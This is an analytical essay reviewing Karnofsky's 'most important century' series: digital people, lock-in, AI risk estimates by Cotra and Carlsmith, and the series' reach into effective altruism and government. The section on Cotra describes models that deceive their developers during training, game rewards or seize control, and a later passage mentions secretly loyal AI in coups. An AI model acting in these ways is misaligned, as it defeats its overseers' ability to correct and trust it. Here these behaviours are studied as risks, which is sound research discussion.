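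## Digital people, permanent lock-in and misaligned AI

The danger those superforecasters were judging is one of several possible consequences of PASTA, and the series has much less research to support its claims about these consequences than its estimates of when PASTA will arrive. Karnofsky describes two main ways the human-run world could end soon after that, through digital people or through misaligned AI, and argues that either could settle the future permanently.

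### People as software

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky (2021) asks readers to imagine a computer simulation of a particular person that reacts to everything in its virtual world, such as the weather or its inbox, just as that person would. In a companion piece, the *Digital People FAQ*, he calls the technology hypothetical but realistic. He mostly assumes that digital people would be conscious, have human rights and be able to do most jobs.

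Digital people would have the same economic effects as the Duplicator, but stronger, because a computer might run them at thousands or millions of times human speed. At 1,000 times, a researcher would complete a 40-year career in about two weeks. One person could make hundreds of temporary copies, have each try to learn a skill in a different way, and keep only the best. Copies that finished a job could retire to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly to save money. Digital people might be poor substitutes for humans in physical jobs because they lack bodies, but Karnofsky thinks they could do all the work needed to build more computers, which could then run more digital people.

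Karnofsky also expects digital people to transform social science. Researchers now need large groups of volunteers to test whether meditation helps people, and the results are often ambiguous. A digital person could have a copy of themselves meditate for several years at high speed and see how it turned out.

Whoever runs a virtual world controls everything in it. A well-run one could abolish hunger, disease and pain, and make physical violence impossible. But if the law let server owners run whatever they liked, they could copy people at will, force the copies to work and experiment on them. Karnofsky thinks the outcome could be very good or very bad, and that the early years might decide which. He wants digital people to have at least basic human rights, and he wants a lot of patience before anyone makes the rules permanent or spreads across the galaxy.

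Little of this was new, as Karnofsky acknowledges. Much of the post draws on *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson tries to predict in detail how a society of "ems", or brain emulations, would work. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had studied brain emulation at Oxford in the late 2000s. Bostrom had also written about "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation has invented every major technology. Karnofsky suggests in his opening post that we could approach that point this century.

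The post does not explain how PASTA would lead to digital people. Creating them would require learning far more about the brain than anyone knows now, and none of the Open Philanthropy reports estimates how long that would take. Karnofsky hedges that any technology that could copy minds and give people extreme control over their experiences would have similar effects. That is reasonable, but it makes digital people an illustration of what could happen rather than a forecast.

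### How a society could stay fixed

Plenty of rulers have wanted to keep power forever, and none has managed it. In a supplement to the series, Karnofsky goes through the reasons and considers how advanced technology might remove them:

- Rulers age and die, and a lot changes when they hand over power. Digital people need not age.
- New generations bring new values. A region whose computers were already full might have no new generation.
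- Governments cannot watch everyone. The operator of a virtual world can, and rulers could copy themselves to help with enforcement.
- Bad weather and shortages upset societies. Digital people would need few resources and could avoid running short for billions of years.
- Most of today's governments want to improve things. Once there was little left to improve, more of them might prefer to keep everything as it was.

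In one of Karnofsky's examples, a dictator reprograms the virtual world to reset itself whenever something threatens his rule. Outsiders could interfere only by reaching the server, which might be light-years away. A free society could use the same method to prevent any dictator from ever taking over.

Stability over billions of years also requires computers that do not gradually corrupt what they store. Karnofsky relies here on *Value lock-in notes* (2021), which the physicist Jess Riedel wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. The method is to keep several copies of everything and correct any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong each year, independently of the others, and machines repair the faulty copies annually. With three copies, the chance that most of them go wrong in the same year is about 0.03%. With 15, the chance of this happening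 even once in a billion years is less than 0.1%. Random errors are therefore a minor obstacle. An enemy who attacks all the copies at once is a bigger one, because the copies then no longer fail independently.

Karnofsky also gives a reason to expect lock-in eventually, even if most governments don't want it. An open society can choose lock-in at any time, and may never open up again once it does. If the chance of lock-in is 1% every thousand years, the chance of avoiding it for a million years is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

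This works only if locked-in societies almost never fail. If they also had a 1% chance of breaking down every thousand years, the world would be locked in only about half the time. A 1% chance of lock-in every thousand years is also only about 0.1% per century, which is weak support for the claim that *this* century is special. Karnofsky answers that digital people could live much faster than we do. At 1,000 times human speed, they would experience 10,000 years in a decade, and the chance of lock-in during that decade would be nearly 10%.

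### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2021), in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, criticised the idea on the day the digital people post came out. He thinks Karnofsky imagines the virtual world as an afterlife, cut off from the work of keeping it running. In Hanson's em economy, ems build the computers, supply the power and write the code, and most have to work nearly all the time to afford to exist. A ruler who kept a large population in a fantasy world would pay for the computers and get nothing back. A less extravagant tyranny would still have to pay for spies and censorship, so it would lose out to societies that don't.

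Resets would be especially expensive because the em economy would change quickly, and a workforce restored from a copy made generations earlier would know only how to do jobs that no longer existed. Hanson also doubts that reading ems' minds would help rulers as much as one might think, since rebels could talk indirectly and the people listening might be lazy, corrupt or rebels themselves.

Hanson makes an exception for a world government, which has no outside competitors, and for places that are much cheaper to defend than to attack. He worries about such regimes because they might bear enormous costs indefinitely. He also thinks ems would make world government more likely, because most of them would live in one or a few big cities.

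A comment under the post, evidently by Karnofsky, suggests that rulers could reset people's minds but keep the results of their research. The rulers would then lose less in a reset, though the workers would still have to relearn their jobs.

Karnofsky returned to the subject in the supplement in November 2021, where he called his original treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and admitted that no in-depth technical report supported it. He accepted that, of the sources of change, competition between societies is the one technology is least likely to remove, but he thought it might end anyway. Whoever developed PASTA a few months early might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead and take over. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and bind themselves to the deal. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. Two of these scenarios are close to Hanson's own exceptions,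 so the disagreement is mostly about how likely the exceptions are, and neither gives a probability.

Karnofsky then divides the long-run future into three possibilities:

- Chosen lock-in: governments fix whatever features of their societies they like, indefinitely.
- Predictable competition: governments control everything except one another, and the most aggressive and hardest-working digital beings end up filling the galaxy. He thinks Hanson's criticism implies something like this.
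- True dynamism: the future stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people have taken steps to prevent the other two.

He argues that if this century determines which of these we get, it could be the most important of all time, even if the result is dynamism. The argument is ingenious but proves less than it seems to. If competition would lead to the same outcome whatever people did, nothing would be determined this century. And by Karnofsky's own reasoning, a dynamic world will probably lock in eventually unless something prevents it. If people set up a lasting safeguard this century, that is itself a form of lock-in. If they don't, the outcome will be determined in some later century.

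### The missing report

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) supplied much of what the series lacked. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that such AI would let people preserve detailed values without losing any information and build institutions that faithfully pursued them. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution, it could last for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

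Finnveden and colleagues' argument does not depend on digital people. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new technology, but an institution could store an AI that had discussed its founders' wishes with them at length, and restart it to consult it on hard cases. They expect such AI to arrive before brain emulation, so lock-in could come sooner than a reader of the series would think.

The paper also considers a problem that copying data does not solve. An AI has to keep learning about the world, and its values might shift as it learns even if the hardware never makes an error. The institution could restart several unaltered copies, brief each differently and compare their answers. Less experienced copies could supervise more experienced ones. The institution could also ban lines of thought that kept causing trouble or, in the extreme, halt philosophy and technology altogether. The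 paper presents this part of the argument as less certain than the part about storing information.

Some of its historical evidence counts against Karnofsky's list. An analysis by Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. The economist Bryan Caplan, however, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. If Sandberg is right, rebellion and invasion matter more than old age. AI might help rulers more with rebellion, since loyal machines serving as soldiers and police would not mutiny.

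The paper's strongest claims concern an institution that already dominates the world, so it does not refute Hanson. It does suggest how such an institution might arise peacefully, since rival powers could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise and then arm them. That would make Karnofsky's division of the galaxy easier to enforce. More recent work also considers violent routes. For example, *Here Are The Pathways* includes coups in which AI systems are secretly loyal to whoever is seizing power.

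Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They say much less about whether anyone would want to build such a society. The paper therefore supports Karnofsky's even odds that a stable galactic civilisation will become possible. But for this century to determine the galaxy's future, somebody also has to create one.

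Such stable institutions require AI that reliably does what its makers intend. If people widely deploy advanced AI without learning how to build it that way, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge instead.

### Saints, Sycophants and Schemers

Karnofsky left the main explanation of misaligned AI to his colleague Cotra. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares AI developers to an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by interviews and trial periods, which three types of candidate can pass: "Saints", who really want to help; "Sycophants", who do whatever pleases the child in the short term; and "Schemers", who want the company for their own purposes and behave well until they have it.

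Developers could be in the same position, because they can learn little from a model's training scores about how it gets them. Cotra illustrates this with invented objects called "thneebs". If every thneeb in the training pictures is red, a network will probably learn to recognise the colour rather than the shape, and its scores will be the same either way. That mistake is harmless, but a powerful model could get high scores in more dangerous ways. A Sycophant rewarded for developing vaccines quickly might secretly release germs it already knows how to treat.

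To see how a Schemer could arise, suppose developers train a model to design drugs. Early on, understanding chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs, so training happens to produce a model that pursues knowledge of chemistry for its own sake. As the model learns more about the world, it works out that it is in training and that its developers want something else. It then behaves exactly as they hope, so that further training doesn't change its real goal, and stops doing so once nobody can stop it from pursuing that goal.

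Cotra presents the optimists' side fairly. They doubt that models will have long-term goals, expect honest models to be the easiest kind for training to find, and think AI systems could police one another. They also expect plenty of chances to practise on weaker systems, and doubt that companies would release a model with a significant chance of being misaligned. Cotra places "significant weight" on the pessimistic answers but gives no probability. She reports only that opinions range from the view that the risk is "essentially made up" to the view that extinction is almost certain. The post explains well how things could go wrong, but it gives a lay reader almost no idea how likely that is.

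### Carlsmith's six premises

Open Philanthropy already had an estimate from five months earlier, in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which divided the danger into six premises about what will happen by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

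| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
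| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%, but he did not give new figures for the separate premises.

He had the most trouble with the third premise. He thought training might remove most of the tendency to seek power, but that companies might use risky systems because they were so profitable or because competitors were using them. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. People would have strong reasons to recall products, pass laws or ban some systems before losing control completely.

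He had limited confidence in the overall estimate. Plausible low and high values for the premises gave results from 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The friends and colleagues he talked to most about AI already worried about it. He also recognized that a long list of premises can make an estimate too low, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability.

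Readers of the series had to follow a link to learn any of this. A footnote to the opening post describes the report as a set of premises that would "collectively imply the problem is a serious one", but does not list the premises or mention the 5%.

Readers could have used the number to check one of Karnofsky's own. Dividing 5.1% by the 65% in the first row gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if such AI becomes possible. Karnofsky puts the chance that the human-run world ends soon after PASTA at 50% or more. His figure covers more, including changes that people choose and changes after 2070, and PASTA may require more capable AI than the systems Carlsmith considers. Still, on Carlsmith's original estimate, most of the 50% has to come from digital people or something equally strange, for which there was no report. Carlsmith's revised estimate implies about 15% or more, if the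 probability of the first premise stays the same, which is closer to Karnofsky's figure but still far below it.

Readers also lost a way to see where they disagreed. When a group of superforecasters assessed the six premises in 2023, they gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three and much lower ones to the rest, and put the overall risk at 1%. They were more worried than he was about the difficulty of building safe systems, but far more confident that people would contain the damage. Cotra's post covers the difficulty of building safe systems much better than it covers whether people would contain the damage.

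Karnofsky may have left the number out because it was so unstable, more than doubling in 13 months. But he published dates for transformative AI that also depended heavily on judgement, and "5%, though it could be anywhere from 1% to 40%" would have been more informative than a spectrum of opinion without numbers.

### The argument without lock-in

At the end of his supplement, Karnofsky writes that most of the spirit of his hypothesis survives without lock-in, "even if we forget about all of it". That would mean dropping his 17% chance that this century fixes the galaxy's future, but keeping his 33% chance that it is our last opportunity to shape the move away from a human-run world. He is right that lock-in matters less to the argument than full automation, without which the transition might not happen.

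The 33% claim is also weakened, though, because having the last chance to shape a transition matters much less if the effects soon fade. The industrial revolution was a permanent change, but nobody in 1750 could have steered it towards a particular kind of society in 2026. If the future stays unpredictable after the transition, Karnofsky should discount our effects on that future, just as he discounts the effects of earlier centuries on the transition.

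The case for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI depends least on whether a government could last forever. Many people alive today could be among the victims, which is reason enough to act whatever happens in a billion years. Human extinction would also be permanent even if no government could be, and Finnveden and colleagues count it as a kind of lock-in. The case for protecting digital people would still partly hold without permanent governments, since the first digital people could suffer terribly under laws that later generations repealed.

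The question of which government or company develops PASTA first would lose the most importance if lock-in were impossible. Rule by a bad winner would still be a catastrophe on the scale of the worst regimes in history, but it would eventually end as theirs did, whereas with lock-in it could last for billions of years.

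## What the series asked of effective altruists and what followed

In the last two posts, which he published on Cold Takes on 14 and 15 September 2021, Karnofsky discusses what readers should do. He thinks much depends on whether it matters more who develops PASTA first or how carefully they do it.

### Caution or competition

*How to make the best of the most important century?* describes two ways of looking at the problem. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is haste. Karnofsky ranks four ways the transition could go, from worst to best:

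- Misaligned AI takes over.
- Rival countries or coalitions race to copy themselves and expand through space, and perhaps go to war.
- Countries negotiate beforehand, for instance over how many digital people each may create.
- The world puts off every irreversible step while people decide together what future they want.

Someone who accepts this ranking will want more trust between the major powers, less money for AI research, and more thought before AI labs publish or scale up their work.

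In the "competition" frame, the main concern is which governments, companies and people are in charge when growth takes off. Someone who thinks this way might try to speed up AI development in less authoritarian countries, or support labs whose leaders seem wise. Many of these actions look harmful in the "caution" frame.

Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but expects people to overrate competition. He argues that beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding a mistake that would hurt everyone, that people are too sure who the good guys are, and that speeding up one's own side can be lucrative. He thinks the right balance depends heavily on how hard it is to align AI, and specialists disagreed about that. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents gave less than a 5% chance that alignment problems would drastically damage the future,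 and others gave more than 95%.

He could therefore recommend only a few things that seemed good in either frame: research on alignment, research on the open strategic questions, work to make governments more thoughtful and inclusive, and communities of people who take these risks seriously, especially inside AI labs and governments. He had little to suggest to donors, and wrote that even $1 trillion sent to the right place would not let everyone stop worrying.

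Building communities is riskier than the other three. A person who joins an AI lab out of concern about AI may also help the lab move faster, and someone who hears that AI will transform the world may decide to build it first. Karnofsky later wrote about both problems at length.

### Vigilance instead of action

Karnofsky, in *Call to Vigilance*, asks readers not to "do something" and then move on. They should take whatever safe steps they can and put themselves in a better position to act later, by learning about AI and policy, moving their careers in a relevant direction and meeting others with the same interests. The one thing they could do immediately was fill in a form describing their skills, so that he or his colleagues could find them when a job came up. (In June 2024 he added a note recommending a similar census by 80,000 Hours, which he thought people were more likely to use.)

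This is a surprisingly small request after ten posts about the future of the galaxy. A commenter on the previous post wanted Karnofsky to hold seminars and give important people incentives to attend. He asks for less because he is uncertain which actions would help. If an action is as likely to do harm as good, and the harm would be as large as the benefit, its expected value is zero however high the stakes are. If research raises the chance of a good result to 60%, the expected value rises to a fifth of the full benefit (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). When the stakes are as high as Karnofsky describes, finding out which actions help is extremely valuable.

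The advice is also close to MacAskill's, although he and Karnofsky disagree about whether this century is special. Both want people to build up knowledge and resources before using them, but MacAskill's patient altruists might wait for centuries, while Karnofsky's readers might have 15 years.

Karnofsky's call for vigilance was riskier than it sounds, because becoming a useful alignment researcher or government adviser can take years, and a reader who waited for clear instructions might have started too late. He did tell people to begin preparing at once, but he gave them little idea what to prepare for.

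### The advice of 2023

He returned to the question in early 2023 with four posts, which he introduced as an improvement on his "pretty lame" earlier suggestions.

The first, on 25 January, was about spreading messages. Karnofsky worried that people would learn that AI could be enormously powerful, fail to absorb the harder point that it could turn against its makers, and rush to build it first. He said he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases, so he wanted people to explain how an AI might come to deceive its developers, not just say that AI was a big deal.

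The series mostly argues that AI is a big deal and could come soon, a message that risked exciting the wrong people. Karnofsky described his precautions in a footnote. He chose a title about a century because he expected it to excite those people less than a shorter period would. He also raised misaligned AI before discussing dates, ended with a post against rushing to act, and accepted podcast invitations without seeking them. These precautions were sensible, though the title may also have made the subject seem less urgent to the people he wanted to reach.

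*Jobs that can help with the most important century* (10 February) is the most practical of the four. Karnofsky recommends alignment research, information security, government, politics, forecasting, and jobs that help other people into the field. He thinks security might matter as much as alignment, because a careful company achieves little if a careless one can steal its AI. Security is also easier to enter, since newcomers can learn from the many security experts who work on other things. He still sees few obvious places to donate, and suggests investing some money where it would pay off if AI advanced quickly, then giving it away when better opportunities appeared. He warns against a "time to be a hero" attitude, which he thinks leads to burnout and bad decisions.

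Taking an ordinary job at an AI company is the contentious option. Karnofsky calls it "a pretty reasonable take" that such jobs do more harm than good by speeding up dangerous technology. But he also lists "successful, careful AI projects" as one of four main ways to reduce the risk, since a leading company that cared about safety could share its research, lobby for regulation and set an example. In 2021 he had placed support for labs with wise leaders under the competition frame, which he feared people would overrate.

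He also had a personal interest in the question. In *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* (20 February), he discloses that his wife works at Anthropic, used to work at OpenAI and owns equity in both. He asks companies to show considerable restraint by putting out fewer flashy demonstrations, deciding in advance when they would stop training more powerful models, and adopting legal structures that let them put humanity ahead of shareholders. At that point he thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by early 2033, three years earlier than the date he gave in the series.

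Karnofsky had much less to suggest to governments. In *How major governments can help with the most important century* (24 February), he wrote that he was nervous about most ways they might get involved. Governments find it hard to drop outdated rules, and he thought they were too inclined to see AI as a race between countries. He mainly wanted them to avoid premature action, hire knowledgeable people, find out how advanced AI was in other countries, and fund alignment research. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of the companies post, Sam Ward agreed with nearly everything except the idea that companies should not encourage governments to pay more attention to AI. Ward thought the technology industry's habit of keeping government away made sense for harmless products but not for artificial general intelligence.

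Within a year Karnofsky had moved some way towards Ward's position. In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* (January 2024), he called international standards a central part of the solution. He wanted developers to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a bioweapon, and regulators or others to stop training that could not be done safely. He put the UK government's AI Safety Institute at the top of his list of employers. He wrote that concrete opportunities had been hard to point to two years earlier, but that this was changing.

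By the time 80,000 Hours published *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky was working at Anthropic and thought there was plenty to do. Wiblin, who interviewed him, quotes him as saying that "whatever your skills are, there is probably a way to use them". Readers who had spent the years since the series preparing, as he had asked, could now find jobs, but those jobs existed because other people had set up organisations and programmes without waiting for strategic clarity.

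### Where effective altruists met the series

80,000 Hours was an important ally of the series. It interviewed Karnofsky in 2021 and published its own summary, *This could be the most important century*. The summary is enthusiastic but describes the practical implications as uncertain. For further reading, it recommends Open Philanthropy's reports and, above them, MacAskill's sceptical 2019 post, so readers could easily find the opposing view.

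By April 2022, "This could be the most important century" was also a section of the *80000 Hours Starter Guide* (2022), straight after the case for reducing existential risks. This was a prominent place, since 58% of respondents to *EA Survey 2022* named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved in effective altruism, compared with 44% for personal contact and 37% for local and university groups. Most of them had presumably joined before the series existed, so the 58% indicates the reach of 80,000 Hours rather than the number of people who read Karnofsky.

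Karnofsky also posted the series on the Effective Altruism Forum, as a sequence with its own introduction, and collected the later advice on LessWrong under the title "Implications of The Most Important Century". The AI Safety Fundamentals governance course, an introduction to AI policy, used the post on AI companies as a reading, and TYPE III AUDIO recorded it for students. The post earned only 38 points and three comments on LessWrong, but the course could bring it to readers long after LessWrong users had lost interest.

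Some listeners came from outside the movement. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the host talked to Karnofsky for nearly two hours and asked whether he regretted Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. The two frames can lead to different judgements of that grant, since it might have won influence over a leading lab or helped to start a race.

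### Whether it changed their priorities

People could read the series without it changing their minds. The best record of what effective altruists think is important is the EA Survey, which runs every year or two and ran in 2020 and late 2022, before and after the series.

Support for work on AI was already growing. David Moss reported in *EA Survey 2020* that ratings for AI risk and animal welfare had risen over the years while those for global poverty had fallen, although poverty still ranked first. In the next survey, about 3,000 people rated how much priority each cause should get, from no resources to top priority. Jamie Elsey and Moss found in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* that AI had roughly caught up with global poverty. They describe AI's rise between 2019 and 2022 as steady.

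| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Self-selected effective altruists | Global poverty rated highest, AI risk about level with research on priorities in second place |
| November–December 2022 | About 3,000 | Global poverty and AI risk about equal at the top, with biosecurity close behind |
| December 2023–January 2024 | About 600 | On average, people would give 30% of resources to global health and 23% to AI |
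| 2024 | About 1,850 | Around 70% rate AI a top or near-top priority, and about as many say so of global health |

If the series had changed many minds, the rise should have become steeper after 2021, but it stayed steady. The series might still have kept up a rise that would otherwise have slowed, but the survey gives no particular reason to think so.

Ratings for biosecurity and nuclear security also rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, though Karnofsky's series is about neither. Elsey and Moss suggest that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine could be responsible, or that effective altruist organisations were promoting concern about existential risks in general. Either explanation would explain some of the rise in AI's ratings independently of Karnofsky's series.

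A change in who answered the survey could also have raised AI's average rating. Highly engaged effective altruists rate AI higher than others do, and their share of respondents grew from 49% in 2020 to 55% in 2022. But this effect must be small, because even if they rated AI a full point higher on the five-point scale, a rise of six percentage points in their share would raise the average by only 0.06.

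Several other influences arrived between the two surveys. The FTX Future Fund began making grants in early 2022, and Scott Alexander, who ran a smaller grants programme, remembered a "sudden influx of money" into the community. In August, MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book for the general public about why future generations matter. Its argument supports work on pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, so it fits the pattern of ratings better than the series does. ChatGPT explains less of this change because OpenAI released it on 30 November, when the survey was already under way, but it could easily explain most of what happened afterwards. By the 2024 survey, according to *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, respondents were slightly more likely to choose AI than global health as their single top cause.

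The more exotic parts of the series seem to have persuaded only a minority. Karnofsky had told 80,000 Hours that most of the people we can help may be digital people in the future. In late 2022, 27% of respondents agreed that most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings, and 43% disagreed. Those who agreed tended to give AI a higher priority, but they may have held both views before 2021.

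Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people by invitation, most of whom were doing or interested in work to improve the long-run future, and asked what had been important in their "journey towards longtermist priority work". The survey closed eight months before Karnofsky's first post, so it can only serve as a baseline. Asking people who entered the field after 2021 the same question would provide much better evidence of the series' influence than any rating of causes.

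Spending on AI safety grew too. Eli Rose, who made community-building grants at Open Philanthropy, commented that it had "really taken off" since 2020. Berger, who had run the organisation alongside Karnofsky, wrote that its annual giving had nearly doubled in two years, to more than $750 million, but that total covers every cause, including five new programme areas. Growth in AI grants would also be poor evidence that the series had an effect. The people who decided on the grants already believed its thesis, and Karnofsky wrote it to explain Open Philanthropy's spending, so the same beliefs led to both the series and the grants.

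The series probably did more to give effective altruists a shared account of why AI mattered than to change their minds. Anyone who already worried about AI could now send a friend one link instead of six technical reports. That kind of influence would show up in surveys as "personal contact" or "80,000 Hours". Karnofsky thought that meeting other interested people was one of the biggest reasons anyone entered the field.

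### Effective altruists who thought it was a mistake

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose arguments about poverty helped inspire effective altruism, had objected to this shift before the series appeared. Rethink Priorities reported in its analysis of the 2019 survey that Singer warned that making existential risk the public face of effective altruism would threaten its chances of becoming a broad movement.

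When the Effective Altruism Forum's front page featured Karnofsky's 2023 post about spreading messages, one user asked the editors to take it down. The user thought that a newcomer who saw "go and spread this message" first would find it cultish, and that the post reinforced a disproportionate focus on AI safety. The post also relied on five or ten others to explain its ideas, which the user saw as a way to keep critics out. Karnofsky replied that many of the links had expandable boxes that gave the gist, but agreed that the post required a lot of background.

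The complaint about focus was fairly common. Longterm Wiki's summary of a Rethink Priorities survey from December 2023 and January 2024 lists too much emphasis on AI and existential risk among members' main concerns after the collapse of FTX. As the table shows, effective altruists in those two months still wanted global health to receive a larger share than AI, on average. They wanted AI to receive more than its estimated actual share in 2019, but less than the movement's leaders had favoured that year.

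The most committed members held views closer to the leaders'. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their top rating only to causes concerned with the long-term future, and 13% only to causes such as global poverty. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%. People may come to care more about the long-term future as they learn more, or, as with Trammell's sceptics, those who disagreed may have been less likely to stay.

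AI's rapid progress since 2022 is a good reason to reject some members' objection that the technology was too remote to deserve so much money, but it does not address Singer's worry about how many people the movement could attract. In the survey of about 600 members, nearly a third thought they would probably not have joined if effective altruism had neglected the causes that interested them at the time.

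## How far the argument reached governments, the press and AI companies

The series has left few direct traces outside effective altruism. The most prominent came on 5 October 2021, three weeks after the last post, when Ezra Klein discussed the series by name on his podcast. In The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021), Klein warns listeners that the episode will go to "some very strange places" and says he has "a lot of trouble believing" the wilder predictions. The headline on the newspaper's website was "How to Do the Most Good", and the summary described a conversation about charitable giving, so someone browsing the site would hardly have guessed that the episode covered such predictions.

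Klein pressed Karnofsky on bottlenecks, such as the need for human trials of any drugs AI might invent and the need for wood to build houses. Karnofsky replied that AI could produce a very large number of candidate drugs at once, even if each then spent years in trials. He also said that failing to turn the new wealth into better lives for humans would be "really bad news" rather than a reason to relax, because a growing population of AI systems could still spread through space. So he was not promising prosperity, and objections about houses and medicine leave much of his argument unanswered.

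Klein's other objection was moral. He argued that people could already feed the hungry and vaccinate poor countries but don't, and that they treat farm animals terribly and would probably treat digital minds no better. He asked why anyone should want to give such a species far more power, instead of sharing what it already has. Karnofsky mostly agreed that the danger was real, though he thought ending poverty would take more growth. If it were up to him, he said, "we would be really slow and deliberate". But it was not up to him, the economic incentives were very strong, and he did not think it viable for the whole world to stop working on AI.

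The interview brought the series to a large general audience, but Klein had closer ties to effective altruism than a typical journalist. He told listeners that the movement had influenced him for five or six years and that he had given a lot of his money through GiveWell.

Kelsey Piper interviewed Karnofsky in March 2023 for Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism. The interview appeared within days of OpenAI's release of GPT-4, under a headline about whether society could adjust at the speed of artificial intelligence. It shows that journalists at Vox considered Karnofsky someone to ask about AI, but it is weaker evidence for the reach of the series, because it was prompted by GPT-4's release. The phrase "the most important century" was still in use in August 2025, at least among podcasters, when Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking used it as the title of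 an episode with Karnofsky.

### A footnote for the Bletchley Park summit

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, which officials prepared for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, contains the clearest reference to the argument in an official document. Footnote 101 cites Karnofsky's post on AI timelines and expert opinion. It comes between a footnote listing three surveys of AI researchers and one citing an article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which argues that artificial general intelligence is not as imminent as people think. The paper therefore treats Karnofsky's post as one of several sources on when advanced AI might arrive. It has more than 190 footnotes and does not set out government policy.

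Other footnotes in the paper cite newer work by Cotra and Davidson. A companion paper by the UK government cites Davidson's 2023 research on how quickly AI might take off. It also cites an essay by two sceptics that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. They had entered the essay in Open Philanthropy's contest for challenges to its views, but it did not win. British officials were evidently reading research from this small community, including research that disagreed with Karnofsky. But they could read the specialists' work directly, so these citations are not evidence that they needed Karnofsky's version for lay readers.

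The single footnote shows that someone who worked on the paper knew of the post, but not that the post changed the paper's recommendations or what ministers did.

### Fellows in Congress

Open Philanthropy reached governments more directly by paying for people to work in them. In January 2022 it recommended $2,869,940 for a technology policy fellowship, which trained fellows and placed them in full-time jobs on AI or biosecurity policy. Of that year's 15 fellows, ten went to think tanks and other organisations outside government, and five went to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a Senate subcommittee, the Pentagon, the health department and the federal cybersecurity agency.

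In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy's money had built a network of AI advisers across Washington. Lazzaro (2023) summarised his findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of the three main allies on AI legislation of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had one of these fellows working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, and his fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

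Critics complained that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies immediately. They also saw a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The arrangement was legal, because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people on loan to the government. Lazzaro called the influence covert, although Open Philanthropy's public grants database names each fellow in the 2022 group and the office that took them. Lazzaro also pointed out that five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of that year's fellowship. Money is an imperfect measure, though, because an adviser in a senator's office may have more influence than several outside lobbyists.

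Remco Zwetsloot ran the fellowship and then turned it into an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), saying that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the start, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that it refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. He said fellows and their hosts chose what to work on, and his examples included checking AI tools for unfairness, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology in Russia. He also said that some former employees of AI companies were among those companies' sharper critics.

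This answers the charge that Open Philanthropy told fellows what to think, but it doesn't fully answer the subtler worry that a funder can influence policy just by choosing what kind of person to train. Zwetsloot's examples help him here because they don't look like the agenda of people who care only about distant catastrophes, though he picked them himself and they may not be representative.

Some effective altruists thought the coverage raised a real issue despite its hostile tone. The person who posted *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA* on their forum complained that the article made the movement sound as if it were "extending shadowy tendrils" into government. But a commenter thought that funders' strategy of working inside AI companies did deserve discussion, and cited Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Elmore has argued that many of the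 movement's institutions won't fund public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing influence.

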